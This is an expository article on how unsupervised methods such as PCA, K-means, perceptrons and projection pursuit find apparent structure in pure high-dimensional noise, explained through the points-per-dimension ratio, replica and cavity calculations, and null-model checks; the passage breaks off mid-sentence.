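# Telling real structure from chance patterns in high-dimensional data

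## What it means to find structure in unlabelled data

Unsupervised learning is the search for patterns in data without labels or correct answers. A geneticist may have the activity of 20,000 genes in a few hundred tumours and want to know whether the tumours fall into types. An astronomer may have the chemical make-up of several thousand stars and want to know which of them formed together. Neither has a list of the true groups to check a result against. In supervised learning the correct answers are available, as with scans that doctors have marked as healthy or diseased, so a method can be scored by counting its errors. Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, give two reasons why unsupervised results are harder to check. There is no target outcome to measure accuracy against, and many methods have no established account of what they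 return when the data contain only chance patterns.

Common methods for finding structure in unlabelled data always return a result, even when the data have no structure. A clustering algorithm set to find three groups will divide any cloud of points into three. When there are few objects and many measurements per object, the groups can look clearly separated even if the data are pure noise.

### Points, directions and clusters

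A data set of this kind is a table with one row per object and one column per measurement. If there are P objects and N measurements, each row gives the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space, and the table is a cloud of P points. Two patients with nearly equal measurements are two points close together. The ratio α = P/N, the number of data points per dimension, largely determines how far an analyst can trust what an algorithm finds in the cloud. α is about 77 for the MNIST training set, a standard collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, but about 0.003 for a study of 100 patients with 30,000 gene measurements each.

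Nobody can look at a cloud in 784 dimensions, so analysts look at its shadows. A projection is the single number that each point gets when one measures it along a chosen direction. If w is an arrow of length 1 and xᵢ is the i-th data point, the projection is

λᵢ = w · xᵢ,

a weighted sum of the N measurements with the components of w as weights. A histogram of the P projections shows how the cloud looks from that one angle.

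Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the angle by a rule: take the direction along which the data vary most. In symbols, it chooses w to maximise

(1/P) Σᵢ (λᵢ − λ̄)²,

where λ̄ is the mean of the projections. The winning direction is the first principal component. The next component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. In their textbook Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove that the same directions also span the flat subspace that lies closest to the points in squared distance, so keeping the most variance and losing the least detail come to the same thing.

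K-means looks for groups instead. It places K centres m₁, …, m_K and divides the points into K sets S₁, …, S_K so as to minimise

Σₖ Σ_{i in Sₖ} ‖xᵢ − mₖ‖²,

the total squared distance from each point to the centre of its own set. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from a guess at the centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Bandeira and colleagues list its weaknesses: it often stalls at a division that is not the best one, the analyst has to choose K beforehand, and the clusters always come out convex, so the method cuts through a group shaped like a crescent. With K set to two or more, it also has no way of returning the answer that there are no groups.

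PCA and K-means are both optimisations. In *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) write PCA and two-cluster K-means in the same form, as minimising an "energy" that sums a contribution from each data point's projections. They can then use replica and cavity methods, which come from the physics of disordered materials and predict the typical result of an optimisation over random data.

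### Why the best of many looks remarkable

Optimisation searches many candidates and picks the best, which can look like real structure by chance alone. Ordinary correlations show the problem most easily. Suppose a researcher records one trait, say blood pressure, in 100 people, together with 30,000 unrelated quantities, so that all the true correlations are zero. In a sample of 100, each measured correlation still scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A value of 0.4 is therefore four standard deviations out, and for a single measurement chosen in advance, chance produces a correlation that far from zero only about once in 27,000 tries. With 30,000 tries, the researcher should expect roughly one such correlation, and the largest will typically be about 0.4.

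Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived a general formula for this effect. With P people and N unrelated measurements, the largest chance correlation has an approximate ceiling of

√(1 − N^(−2/(P−2))),

which is 0.44 in the example. His argument is geometric. After centring and rescaling, each column of the table becomes an arrow of length 1 in a space with one axis per person, and the correlation between two columns is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The trait is one more arrow, pointing in a random direction. The largest correlation then depends on how close the nearest of the N arrows happens to lie. More arrows leave less room to be far from all of them. The ceiling holds however the measurements depend on one another, and independent measurements come close to it when N is large.

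The formula also shows that recruiting more people lowers the ceiling much more than taking fewer measurements does. With 100 people, cutting the measurements from 30,000 to 300 lowers it only from 0.44 to 0.33. Recruiting 1,000 people and keeping all 30,000 measurements lowers it to 0.14.

Chance correlations get even stronger when the search can combine variables. In *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) simulated 60 observations of 800 and then of 6,400 independent variables, 1,000 times each. The largest correlation between the first variable and any other rose with the number of variables. They then looked for the weighted combination of any four other variables that best matched the first. With 6,400 variables, the best one was practically indistinguishable from the first variable. There are about 70 trillion ways to choose the four, and the weights can be fitted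 separately for each choice.

PCA combines all N measurements at once and can adjust their weights freely. K-means with two clusters can divide 100 points in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Because PCA takes only one command to run, its user can easily overlook the size of its search, which would be obvious to someone who had run 30,000 correlations.

A simpler form of this problem is called multiple comparisons. The more tests one runs, the more of them will be significant by chance. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, retell a story by the statistician John Tukey about a young scientist who runs 250 independent tests and is delighted that 11 are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would give 12.5 on average. With separate tests, one can count them and make the significance threshold stricter to match. A search over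 directions covers a continuum, so there are no separate tests to count, and the size of the chance effect has to be worked out from theory or simulation.

### When errors stop averaging out

Classical statistics developed around tables with many rows and few columns. If 10,000 people each supply five measurements, averaging removes nearly all the noise, and any remaining pattern is probably real. Bandeira and colleagues state the principle for PCA, which uses the sample's variances and covariances. These converge to their true values as the number of samples P grows and the number of measurements N stays fixed, but they may not converge if N grows along with P.

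If we average P points from a cloud of pure noise with standard deviation 1 in every dimension, our estimate of its centre is off by about 1/√P in each coordinate, which is tiny when P is large. But the squared errors across all N coordinates add up to about N/P, or 1/α. With as many dimensions as points, the estimated centre is therefore about one standard deviation from the true one. More points do not reduce this error if the number of dimensions grows at the same pace.

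Fan and colleagues give the example of a portfolio of 1,000 stocks, which has 500,500 variances and covariances to estimate. Even if each estimate is accurate on its own, the table as a whole can be badly wrong. An optimiser makes this worse because it selects the combination of measurements in which the small errors line up. Bandeira and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a perfectly round cloud in 500 dimensions and found that the variances along the principal components spread widely around their common true value. They remark that someone shown only these variances could mistake the spread for low-dimensional structure.

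In the high-dimensional regime, P and N are both large and α is an ordinary number such as 0.5 or 2. Advani and colleagues place much of modern neuroscience there, with recordings of around 100 neurons over around 100 trials. Intuition from two or three dimensions fails in this regime. For example, when α is at most 2, random points scattered evenly around a centre typically all lie on one side of some plane through that centre. Such apparent structure shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√α, so halving it takes four times as many points per dimension.

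### Comparing a result with chance

The basic safeguard is a null model, an explicit method for generating data without the claimed structure. The analyst runs the same procedure on the generated data and compares the results. To test a claim about clusters, the analyst might generate a single round cloud with as many points and dimensions as the real data. If K-means splits that cloud just as cleanly, the clean split in the real data is not evidence of groups.

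A permutation test builds the null model from the data themselves by shuffling them to destroy the claimed relation, then rerunning the analysis to see what chance alone gives. Donoho and Jin did this with data on 3,571 genes from 38 leukaemia patients, who had one of two forms of the disease. They computed one overall score for whether any genes differ between the two forms. Then, 1,000 times, they shuffled each gene's values among the patients and recomputed the score. The real score had a P-value (the probability that chance alone gives a score at least as extreme) of about 0.01. When they used idealised normal noise as the null model instead, the same score had a P-value of about 0.00005. Both results count against pure chance, but the 200-fold difference between them comes entirely from the choice of null model, so an overly idealised one can make the evidence look much stronger than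 it is.

Held-out data are data that the analyst keeps out of the search and uses only to check its result. In the blood pressure example, the winning measurement's correlation of 0.4 would fall to near zero, give or take 0.1, in a fresh group of 100 people. Clusters are harder to check because the fresh group has no correct answers to predict. Chang and colleagues suggest clustering the two parts of the data separately, training a classifier to reproduce the clusters of the first part, applying it to the second, and counting how often its labels agree with the clusters found there. They advise splitting the data before any other step, including cleaning. Some methods cannot be checked this way because they cannot place a new point in an existing result.

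Null models and permutation tests guard against false alarms. To learn what a method misses, researchers add a known pattern, called a planted signal, to simulated or theoretical data and check whether the method recovers it. By weakening the pattern or reducing the amount of data, they can find the detection threshold, below which a given method, or every possible method, fails to tell the pattern from noise.

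### Presence, location and meaning

Saying that patients with a certain illness fall into four biological types implies that the data differ from noise, that the patients have been sorted into the right groups, and that biology is what unites each group. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

*Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (Huleihel, 2026) distinguishes detection, which means deciding whether a random network contains a planted pattern of unusually dense links, from recovery, which means finding the nodes and links that form it. Recovery is usually harder. For example, suppose a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns is filled with independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mean is then raised to 0.05 inside a hidden block of 300 rows and 300 columns. The sum of all the entries combines the evidence from the whole table and lies on average 4.5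 standard deviations above zero, which is strong evidence that something is there. But locating the block requires evidence about individual rows, and each row that crosses the block has its total raised by only about half a standard deviation, so the row totals give little idea of where the block is.

Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, studies a symmetric version of this model. For some block sizes and strengths, an exhaustive search could find the block, but no known algorithm can do so in a practical time. Li shows that no such algorithm exists if a widely used conjecture about problems of this kind is true.

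The formulas in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) show how wide the gap can be between detecting that effects exist and identifying them. Suppose that 250 out of a million measured features carry a real effect, all of the same size. For very large numbers of features, the formulas imply that one can detect that some effect exists once its size passes about 1.7 standard deviations of the noise. Identifying most of the 250 takes an effect of about 4.1 standard deviations, and identifying all of them without error takes about 8.6. Between 1.7 and 4.1, a researcher can correctly conclude that some features carry an effect without being able to list them reliably.

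More data of the same kind may not settle what a cluster means. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, notes that there is no agreed definition of a cluster and argues that there cannot be a single one, because people cluster for different purposes. A firm that divides its customers into segments for a mailing has what he calls a constructive aim, and its segments can be useful without matching any real divide. A doctor who wants to discover kinds of disease has a realist aim. Hennig argues that the data alone are never enough for this, because the researcher must also say what would count as a real kind and how it should show up in the measurements. Real categories need not form clusters, since men and women, for example, may answer an attitude survey in much the same way.

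Researchers can also misinterpret a pattern that is not due to chance. Fan and colleagues warn that gene measurements carry systematic biases from the conditions of each experiment, and that these can become more severe when researchers pool data from several sources. Samples from two laboratories might then form two clusters. A permutation test would rule out chance, and held-out samples from the same laboratories would fall into the same two groups. It would still be wrong to call the clusters two types of the disease, but only evidence outside the table would reveal the mistake, such as a record of which laboratory handled each sample, or a trial in which both groups responded to treatment alike.

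## Three standard algorithms applied to pure noise

Running an algorithm on pure noise shows how much apparent structure it can produce by chance. Advani and colleagues did this for three standard algorithms, both in theory and by simulation. They generated 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, so α = 2. They drew each coordinate independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The points therefore formed a round cloud centred on the origin, with no groups and no special direction.

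When they projected the cloud on a random direction, the histogram was a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as expected. They then used each algorithm to find a direction. Hebbian learning finds the direction of the cloud's centre of mass, and along that direction the bell curve had shifted to a mean of about 0.71. Along the first principal component, it had widened to a standard deviation of about 1.71. K-means with K = 2 divided the cloud into what looked like two separate clusters. The theory, which is only approximate for K-means, predicts a gap between them from −0.71 to 0.71.

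### The algorithms as energies

All three algorithms choose w, an arrow of length 1, to minimise an energy of the form

E(w) = Σᵢ V(λᵢ),

summed over the projections λᵢ of the data points on w. Only the function V differs.

Hebbian learning uses V(λ) = −λ, so minimising the energy maximises the sum of the projections. That sum equals w · (x₁ + … + x_P), which is largest when w points along the sum of the data points, and hence towards their centre of mass. PCA uses V(λ) = −λ², so minimising the energy maximises the sum of the squared projections. For a cloud centred on the origin, this picks out the direction of greatest variance.

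K-means with two clusters has two arrows, w₁ and w₂, which point at the two centres. Advani and colleagues simplify the problem by placing all data points at one fixed distance from the origin, and both centres likewise. Noise in many dimensions nearly satisfies this anyway: in 1,000 dimensions the points lie about 31.6 from the origin, give or take 0.7. The nearer centre is then the one on which the point has the larger projection, and the energy per point is

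V(λ₁, λ₂) = −max(λ₁, λ₂) = −½(λ₁ + λ₂) − ½|λ₁ − λ₂|.

The two terms involve different directions. The algorithm behaves like Hebbian learning along w₁ + w₂, so the cloud appears shifted in that direction too. Along w₁ − w₂, which runs from one centre to the other, the energy falls as points move away from zero on either side. When w₁ − w₂ is rescaled to length 1, this part of the problem has V(λ) = −|λ|, and it produces the apparent clusters.

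### The replica calculation

The replica method predicts the lowest energy that a search over a typical noise cloud can reach. It first assigns every direction w a probability proportional to e^(−βE(w)). When β is small, all directions are about equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on directions with low energy, and in the limit only the best direction remains. Physicists use the same formula for a material at a temperature proportional to 1/β, so the limit corresponds to cooling to absolute zero. Adding up e^(−βE(w)) over all directions gives a number Z, and for large β the lowest energy is −(ln Z)/β.

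Z depends on the particular cloud. But when P and N are large, ln Z per dimension hardly varies from one random cloud to the next, so its average over all possible clouds also describes any typical one. Averaging a logarithm is difficult, whereas averaging a whole-number power of Z is much easier. The identity

ln Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0

connects the two. For a whole number n, Zⁿ describes n copies of the arrow, the replicas, all facing the same cloud.

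The next step is to average over the noise. Each random point has one projection on each of the n arrows. These n numbers follow a joint normal distribution, and their correlations are the cosines of the angles between the arrows. After averaging, the calculation therefore depends only on the overlaps between replicas, not on the individual data points. All replicas share the same cloud, so their energies are low in the same directions, which favours large overlaps. But n arrows can be arranged at wide angles in far more ways than close together, and this favours small overlaps. When N is large, a single balance between these two effects dominates the average.

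To find it, Advani and colleagues assume that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q. This assumption, called replica symmetry, amounts to supposing that the good directions all lie in one region rather than in many separate ones. They then extend the formula they derived for whole numbers n to n = 0. This step has no general proof, and they describe the method as powerful but non-rigorous.

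Finally, they let β grow without limit. All replicas settle on the best direction, so q approaches 1, and the remaining difference 1 − q shrinks as Δ/β. The number Δ measures how easily the best direction turns when the data change. It is now the only unknown, and its correct value makes the following expression stationary:

α ⟨ min over λ of [(λ − z)²/(2Δ) + V(λ)] ⟩ − 1/(2Δ).

Here z is a random number from the standard bell curve, and the angle brackets stand for the average over z.

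### Adding one point to the cloud

The cavity method leads to the same expression and explains what it means. Leave one point out of the cloud and find the best direction for all the others. The omitted point had no influence on this direction, so its projection z is an ordinary draw from the bell curve. Now put the point back and search again. The best direction turns slightly, and the projection of the point changes from z to a new value λ*, which minimises

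(λ − z)²/(2Δ) + V(λ).

The first term is the increase in the total energy of the other points. The direction already minimized that energy, so any turn raises it, roughly in proportion to the square of the change in direction. The second term is the energy of the new point. Δ usually falls as α rises, because each new point has less effect on a direction fitted to many points.

The left-out point was arbitrary, so the same argument applies to every point. The analyst's histogram is therefore a bell curve with every point moved from its chance value z to λ*.

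This also explains why held-out data can show that the structure is illusory. The search did not use the new points, so each one's projection is still z. If Advani and colleagues had projected 2,000 new noise points onto the directions they had found, all the histograms would have followed the standard bell curve, with no shift, extra width or gap.

The size of the movement follows from the condition on Δ. Setting the derivative of the expression with respect to Δ to zero gives

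⟨(λ* − z)²⟩ = 1/α.

So the root-mean-square movement is 1/√α, whichever V the algorithm uses. The squared movements of all P points add up to P/α = N, or one unit for each dimension in which the arrow can turn. The three algorithms differ only in how they distribute this total among the points.

### The shift, the stretch and the gap

With V(λ) = −λ, the minimum lies at λ* = z + Δ. Every point moves by the same amount, so Δ must be 1/√α. The histogram keeps its standard deviation of 1, and its mean moves from 0 to 1/√α. This result can be derived without replicas, because the shift is the error in the estimated centre of a noise cloud, and the square of that error is about N/P.

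With V(λ) = −λ², the minimum lies at λ* = z/(1 − 2Δ), so every projection grows by the same factor. If the factor is c, the movement of a point is (c − 1)z, and its mean square is (c − 1)². Setting this equal to 1/α gives

c = 1 + 1/√α.

The histogram is still a bell curve around zero, but its standard deviation is now 1 + 1/√α. At α = 2, the variance along the first principal component is 2.9, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. This variance, (1 + 1/√α)², is the upper edge of the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which describes the variances along all the principal components of noise.

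With V(λ) = −|λ|, the minimum lies at z + Δ if z is positive and at z − Δ if z is negative. Every point again moves by 1/√α, but now away from zero. The bell curve splits at zero and its halves move apart, leaving no points between −1/√α and 1/√α.

Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, proved that when P and N are large, no direction through a noise cloud gives a histogram more than 1/√α from the standard bell curve. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square movement of points that turns one into the other. The first principal component reaches this limit. An algorithm with a different V can produce other shapes, but only within the same limit.

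All these effects would pass an ordinary significance test. The mean of 2,000 standard normal numbers has a standard error of 0.022. A mean of 0.71 is therefore 32 standard errors from zero, which would be overwhelming evidence if the analyst had fixed the direction in advance. Collecting more data does not weaken this false evidence. The shift shrinks as 1/√α and the standard error as 1/√P, so their ratio is always √N. In 1,000 dimensions, the shift along the Hebbian direction is about 32 standard errors whether there are 2,000 points or two million.

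The K-means picture is just as persuasive. The theory predicts an empty strip between −0.71 and 0.71, where a standard bell curve has 52% of its points. It also puts the means of the two groups at −1.5 and 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group, so the means are five standard deviations apart. Part of this separation comes from cutting the data in two. When an ordinary bell curve is cut at zero, the means of the halves are already 2.6 of their own standard deviations apart. Any comparison of two K-means clusters along the line between their centres has to allow for both effects.

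### How slowly the illusion fades

The table gives the predictions of the 1/√α law for noise in 1,000 dimensions.

| Points | α | Mean along the Hebbian direction | Standard deviation along the first principal component | Predicted K-means gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.41 | −1.41 to 1.41 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.71 | −0.71 to 0.71 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 0.35 | 1.35 | −0.35 to 0.35 |
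| 100,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

A shift of 0.1 thus requires α = 100, or 100,000 points. Noise the same size as the MNIST digits dataset, where α is about 77, would still show a shift of 0.11. Noise the same size as a study of 100 patients and 30,000 genes would show a shift of about 17 standard deviations.

These figures are for measurements that are all independent and equally variable. Real measurements usually are not, so an analyst cannot simply take the null model for a particular data set from this table.

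### Where the K-means theory is approximate

Advani and colleagues report that the theory is exact for Hebbian learning and PCA, and their simulated histograms agree with it. For K-means, the simulation does not match the predicted gap perfectly, though they describe the corrections as relatively small. They attribute the mismatch to the kink in |λ| at zero, which breaks replica symmetry, and cite a replica study of two-group clustering by Lootens and Van den Broeck (1995), *Analyzing Cluster Formation by Replica Method*. A point near zero can be assigned to either side, and its assignment affects the best direction and hence the assignments of other points near zero. Many different divisions of the cloud can therefore be almost equally good, so the assumption that the replicas all have the same overlap fails.

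The size of the error is known for one case. *Studying Hopfield models via fully lifted random duality theory* (Stojnic, 2023) analyses a model of memory in neural networks. One version of the model involves the same optimisation, which gives each noise point a plus or minus sign to make the signed sum of the points as long as possible. For P = N, the replica-symmetric theory puts the average distance of the projections from zero at 1 + √(2/π), or about 1.798. Stojnic's more refined calculation gives 1.7788, about 1% less. Earlier proofs that he recounts had already shown that the true value is strictly below the replica-symmetric one.

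*Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found* (Montanari and Zhou, 2024) gives a conjectured formula for noise searches with any V that allows for broken replica symmetry. As in the cavity picture, the formula balances each point's gain in its own term against the square of its movement, but it describes the overlaps with a function instead of a single number.

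The estimate of the gap could be inaccurate even if the average distance from zero is accurate, because the points next to the gap are the ones whose side is in doubt. But the gap itself is real. Let S be the sum of the points in one group minus the sum of the points in the other. For two groups of about equal size, K-means tries to make S as long as possible. Moving a point x from the first group to the second changes the squared length of S by −4 x · S + 4‖x‖². If no such move helps, x · S must be at least ‖x‖², which is about N, so the projection of x on the direction of S is at least about N divided by the length of S. At α = 2, the upper bound on the average distance from zero is 1.505, so S is at most 1.505 P long and the projection is at least about 1/(2 × 1.505) = 0.33. The best division of the cloud therefore leaves the strip from −0.33 to 0.33 empty, where a bell curve would have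 26% of its points.

In practice Lloyd's algorithm can stop before it reaches the best division, and with very few points per dimension it may not move any points at all, because each point pulls the centre of its own group towards itself. Suppose an analyst starts the algorithm by dividing 100 patients, each with 30,000 pure-noise measurements, into two random groups of 50. A patient's squared distance is about 29,400 from the centre of their own group and 30,600 from the other centre. The difference of 1,200 is 17 times its chance variation, so every patient stays in their starting group and the algorithm returns the random groups as its result. In the cloud with α = 2, the difference is only 0.71 times its chance variation, so about a quarter of the points change groups in the first round.

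Silva-Sánchez and Lederman (2025), in *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, proved that the same thing can happen when the data contain two real clusters. With strong noise, few samples and enough dimensions, almost every division of the data is a fixed point, where Lloyd's algorithm stops. Adding dimensions can make the algorithm perform worse even though they carry extra information about the clusters. A follow-up, *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2026), proves that this failure can occur even when other methods recover the clusters trivially, and that Hartigan's version of K-means avoids it. Hartigan's version moves points one at a time and allows for each point's effect on the centres. On pure noise, a better search still finds a false division, but a more convincing one.

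### Separating random labels with a plane

K-means chooses which points go together, but noise can also appear to support a grouping fixed beforehand. Suppose each point in a noise cloud is coloured black or white by a coin toss. A perceptron, a simple model of a neuron that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive, then has to find a plane through the origin that separates all the black points from the white ones.

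The Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli solved the problem in 1852, as Kinzel (1997) recounts in *Phase transitions of neural networks*. There are 2^P ways to colour P points. If every set of N points is linearly independent, as it is for random points, the number of colourings that a plane can separate is

C = 2 Σᵢ (P − 1 choose i), with i running from 0 to N − 1.

For P up to N, a plane can separate every colouring. At P = 2N it can separate exactly half of them, and the fraction drops abruptly around that value. In 1,000 dimensions, a plane can separate all but about one in a million colourings of 1,800 points, but only about one in 100,000 colourings of 2,200 points. As N grows, the drop becomes a sharp threshold at α = 2.

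Kinzel illustrates the result with 250 points in 200 dimensions, each randomly coloured black or white. The chance that no plane separates the colours is about 4 × 10⁻²³. A simple learning rule, which corrects the weights whenever a point falls on the wrong side of the plane, found a view in which a clear gap divided the black points from the white.

The replica calculation gives the same threshold. Reflecting every white point through the origin leaves the noise statistically unchanged and turns the task into finding a plane with every point on its positive side. V is then 1 for a negative projection and 0 for a positive one, so the energy is the number of errors. Below the threshold, many directions have zero energy, and q is the typical overlap between two of them. As α rises, the region of zero-energy directions shrinks, and q reaches 1 at α = 2. Replica symmetry is a sound assumption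 here because this region is an intersection of half-spheres and so is always connected.

In a study of 100 patients with 30,000 gene measurements each, α is far below 1, so a plane can perfectly separate any two groups of patients, such as the sick and the healthy or those born on even and odd dates. If the measurements were pure noise, the same plane would classify new patients correctly only about half the time.

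## Searching noise for a projection of any chosen shape

Hebbian learning, PCA and K-means each look for one kind of pattern, while projection pursuit lets the analyst choose the kind. The analyst picks a projection index, which is a formula that scores the histogram of projections along any direction, and a computer searches for the direction w with the best score. The index might reward clumps, gaps, lopsidedness or any departure from a bell curve. *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions* (Zhang, Ye and Wang, 2023) traces the idea to Joseph Kruskal in 1969 and the first working version to Jerome Friedman and John Tukey in 1974.

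PCA is the special case in which the index is the variance. Other indices can find patterns that PCA misses. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, consider data in which a few directions carry a real pattern, the others carry bell-shaped noise, and all have about the same variance. No direction stands out by its variance, but the histograms along the informative directions are not bell-shaped.

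### Why a view without a bell curve seemed informative

Most projections of high-dimensional data look like bell curves, whether or not the data have structure. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved this under fairly mild conditions in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*. Suppose the data points are random corners of a cube in 1,000 dimensions, so that every measurement is either −1 or 1. The histogram along any axis of the cube consists of two spikes. But along a random direction, each projection is a sum of 1,000 small independent terms. Such sums follow a bell curve, so random projections would almost never reveal the cube's corners.

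This result seemed to justify the search, because if nearly all projections are bell-shaped, one that isn't must be special. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019), which applies the method to gene activity in single cells, states the theorem and concludes that non-Gaussian projections are "rare and interesting".

Projections of pure noise that don't look like a bell curve are rare, but the theorem is about directions chosen without looking at the data, and projection pursuit searches for the exceptions. The chance that a direction fixed in advance shows a particular shape other than the bell curve shrinks exponentially with the number of points P, because all the points have to fall into that shape. The number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions N. Whether the search finds the shape therefore depends on α = P/N.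 As Montanari and Zhou recount, Diaconis and Freedman proved that even the least bell-like projection of a noise cloud approaches the bell curve when α grows without limit, but not when α settles at a finite value.

### More dimensions than points

In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) largely worked out which shapes projections of noise can have at each value of α. They assumed a round noise cloud, as in the previous section. The table gives their conditions for shapes with mean zero.

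| Points per dimension | Shapes that some direction shows | Shapes that no direction shows |
|---|---|---|
| α → 0 | Any shape | None |
| α between 0 and 1 | Any shape with variance below 1/α − 1 | Any shape with variance above (1 + 1/√α)² |
| α above 1 | A share 1/(αL) of the points in any shape with variance below L − 1, for any L above 1, and the rest in a bell curve | Any shape whose cumulative curve differs from the bell curve's by more than C√(ln α/α), where C is a constant |
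| α → ∞ | Only the bell curve | Everything else |

The construction behind the second row is short. Zhang and colleagues set it out as a recipe and use it to draw examples. First choose a value aᵢ for each point, so that the P values together have the desired shape. The analyst now needs a direction w with w · xᵢ = aᵢ for every i. That makes P equations in N unknowns, and with P below N they have infinitely many solutions. The shortest is

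w₀ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹a,

where X is the data table with one row per point and a is the list of chosen values. For noise, the squared length of w₀ is close to (a₁² + … + a_P²)/(N − P), which equals the variance of the chosen shape divided by 1/α − 1. If this comes to less than 1, the analyst can add an arrow at right angles to all the data points and bring the total length up to 1. The added arrow changes none of the projections, so every point lands exactly on its chosen value.

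For 100 patients with 30,000 noise measurements each, 1/α − 1 is 299. Any shape with a standard deviation below 17.3 therefore appears along some direction, but none with a standard deviation above 18.3 does. The analyst can also choose each patient's position within the shape, so that one direction, for example, lines the patients up in alphabetical order. Bickel and colleagues extended the result to many other kinds of independent measurements, with a slightly stricter limit on the variance of (1/√α − 1)², which allows a standard deviation of 16.3 for the 100 patients.

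When α is above 1, there are too many equations to solve for every point, but the same construction works for some of the points. In the earlier cloud of 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, with L = 10, the analyst can pick 100 points, place 50 at −2.9 and 50 at 2.9, and leave the other 1,900 in a bell curve. An ordinary bell curve of 2,000 points has about four beyond 2.9 on each side. The view would seem to show a large main population and two rare subtypes, a kind of result biologists look for in cell data.

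According to Montanari and Zhou, Bickel and colleagues conjectured that for α above 1, every attainable shape is a mixture with a bell-shaped part. K-means provides a counterexample, because its best division of a noise cloud leaves an empty strip around zero, where a bell-shaped part would put some points.

### How far the shapes can lie from a bell curve

For α above 1, the table leaves many shapes undecided. Montanari and Zhou's bound rules out a good number of them, because it keeps every projection of noise within a 2-Wasserstein distance of 1/√α from the standard bell curve. For two histograms with equal numbers of points, this distance is the root-mean-square difference between their values when the values are paired in order from smallest to largest. The bound also implies that the standard deviation of a projection cannot exceed 1 + 1/√α, the same upper limit that Bickel and colleagues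 found for α below 1.

The Hebbian shift, the PCA stretch and the predicted K-means split all reach this bound exactly. Each moves the points of a bell curve by 1/√α in root mean square without changing their order, so pairing by rank matches every moved point with its own starting value. At α = 2, all three histograms are 0.71 from the bell curve, although one looks like a shifted cloud, one like a wide cloud and one like two clusters. The K-means split reaches the bound only in the simple theory; Stojnic's refined calculation shows that the real points fall slightly short of it.

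An analyst can use the bound as a quick test. A flat histogram with standard deviation 1 lies 0.21 from the bell curve, so noise cannot produce one with more than about 22 points per dimension. With fewer points, the bound does not rule this out. Scatter plots need a larger allowance because a two-dimensional view of noise can lie at least √(2/α) from a round bell-shaped cloud, or 1 at α = 2.

A shape within the bound may still be impossible. Two equal spikes at −1 and 1 are 0.64 from the bell curve, so the bound rules them out only above α = 2.5. But a direction has only N adjustable components and can fix the projections of at most about N points, so when α is above 1, no direction through noise can project every point onto the two spikes. Montanari and Zhou proved a general version of this. For example, it implies that when α is above 1, no direction can produce a bell curve whose values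 are rounded to the nearest hundredth, although the rounding moves the points by only about 0.003.

The bound applies to pure noise. When the data contain real structure, a search may find it or may find only what Mukherjee and colleagues call "a mirage of signal in a Gaussian desert". They proved that when α is large enough, the histograms along all directions at once are nearly as far from the bell curve as they would be with an unlimited sample. The least bell-like direction then lies mostly within the dimensions that carry the real pattern, and its component outside them shrinks as the pattern gets stronger. The proof doesn't establish how large α must be in practice, and it assumes that the analyst can find the least bell-like direction, for which they had no efficient algorithm.

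### Which shapes an efficient algorithm can find

A noise cloud may contain a direction with a striking histogram that no practical search would find. Such a direction is unlikely to mislead an analyst, so a null model for projection pursuit should be based on what a search can find. In *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) establish what Lipschitz algorithms can find. An algorithm is Lipschitz if a small change in the data changes its chosen direction by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and the multiple does not grow with the number of dimensions. Many common gradient-based methods meet this condition.

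The proof reveals the data table gradually from behind masking noise, with nothing visible at time t = 0 and everything visible at t = 1. At each moment, every data point has a projection on the average of all the directions the algorithm might still choose, given what is visible so far. This projection starts at zero and wanders to its final value. If the analyst had fixed the direction in advance, each point's path would be an ordinary random walk whose final value follows the standard bell curve.

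A search can change these paths in two ways. It can add a steady push, b, or it can make the random steps larger or smaller by a factor σ. Both may differ from point to point and from moment to moment. Huang and colleagues proved that both draw on a limited budget. For histograms that record only how far each point lies from zero, and not on which side, the push is unnecessary and the rule is

⟨(σ − 1)²⟩ ≤ 1/α at every time t,

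with the average taken over the data points. In the general case the square of the push counts towards the same limit, and the step term carries a weight of at least 1. A Lipschitz algorithm can come as close as one likes to every shape that some plan within the budget produces. For shapes clearly outside this set, the chance of success shrinks exponentially as N grows.

The total of 1/α also appeared in the cavity calculation, as the mean squared movement of the points. Here, the limit applies at every moment, so the algorithm cannot save part of the total for later. The PCA stretch meets this condition by making every step larger by a factor of 1 + 1/√α, and the Hebbian shift meets it with a constant push of 1/√α.

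The perfect K-means split breaks the rule. It requires every point to move away from zero on its own side, but which side that is remains uncertain until late in the process. Working through the rule for this case gives a required spending of

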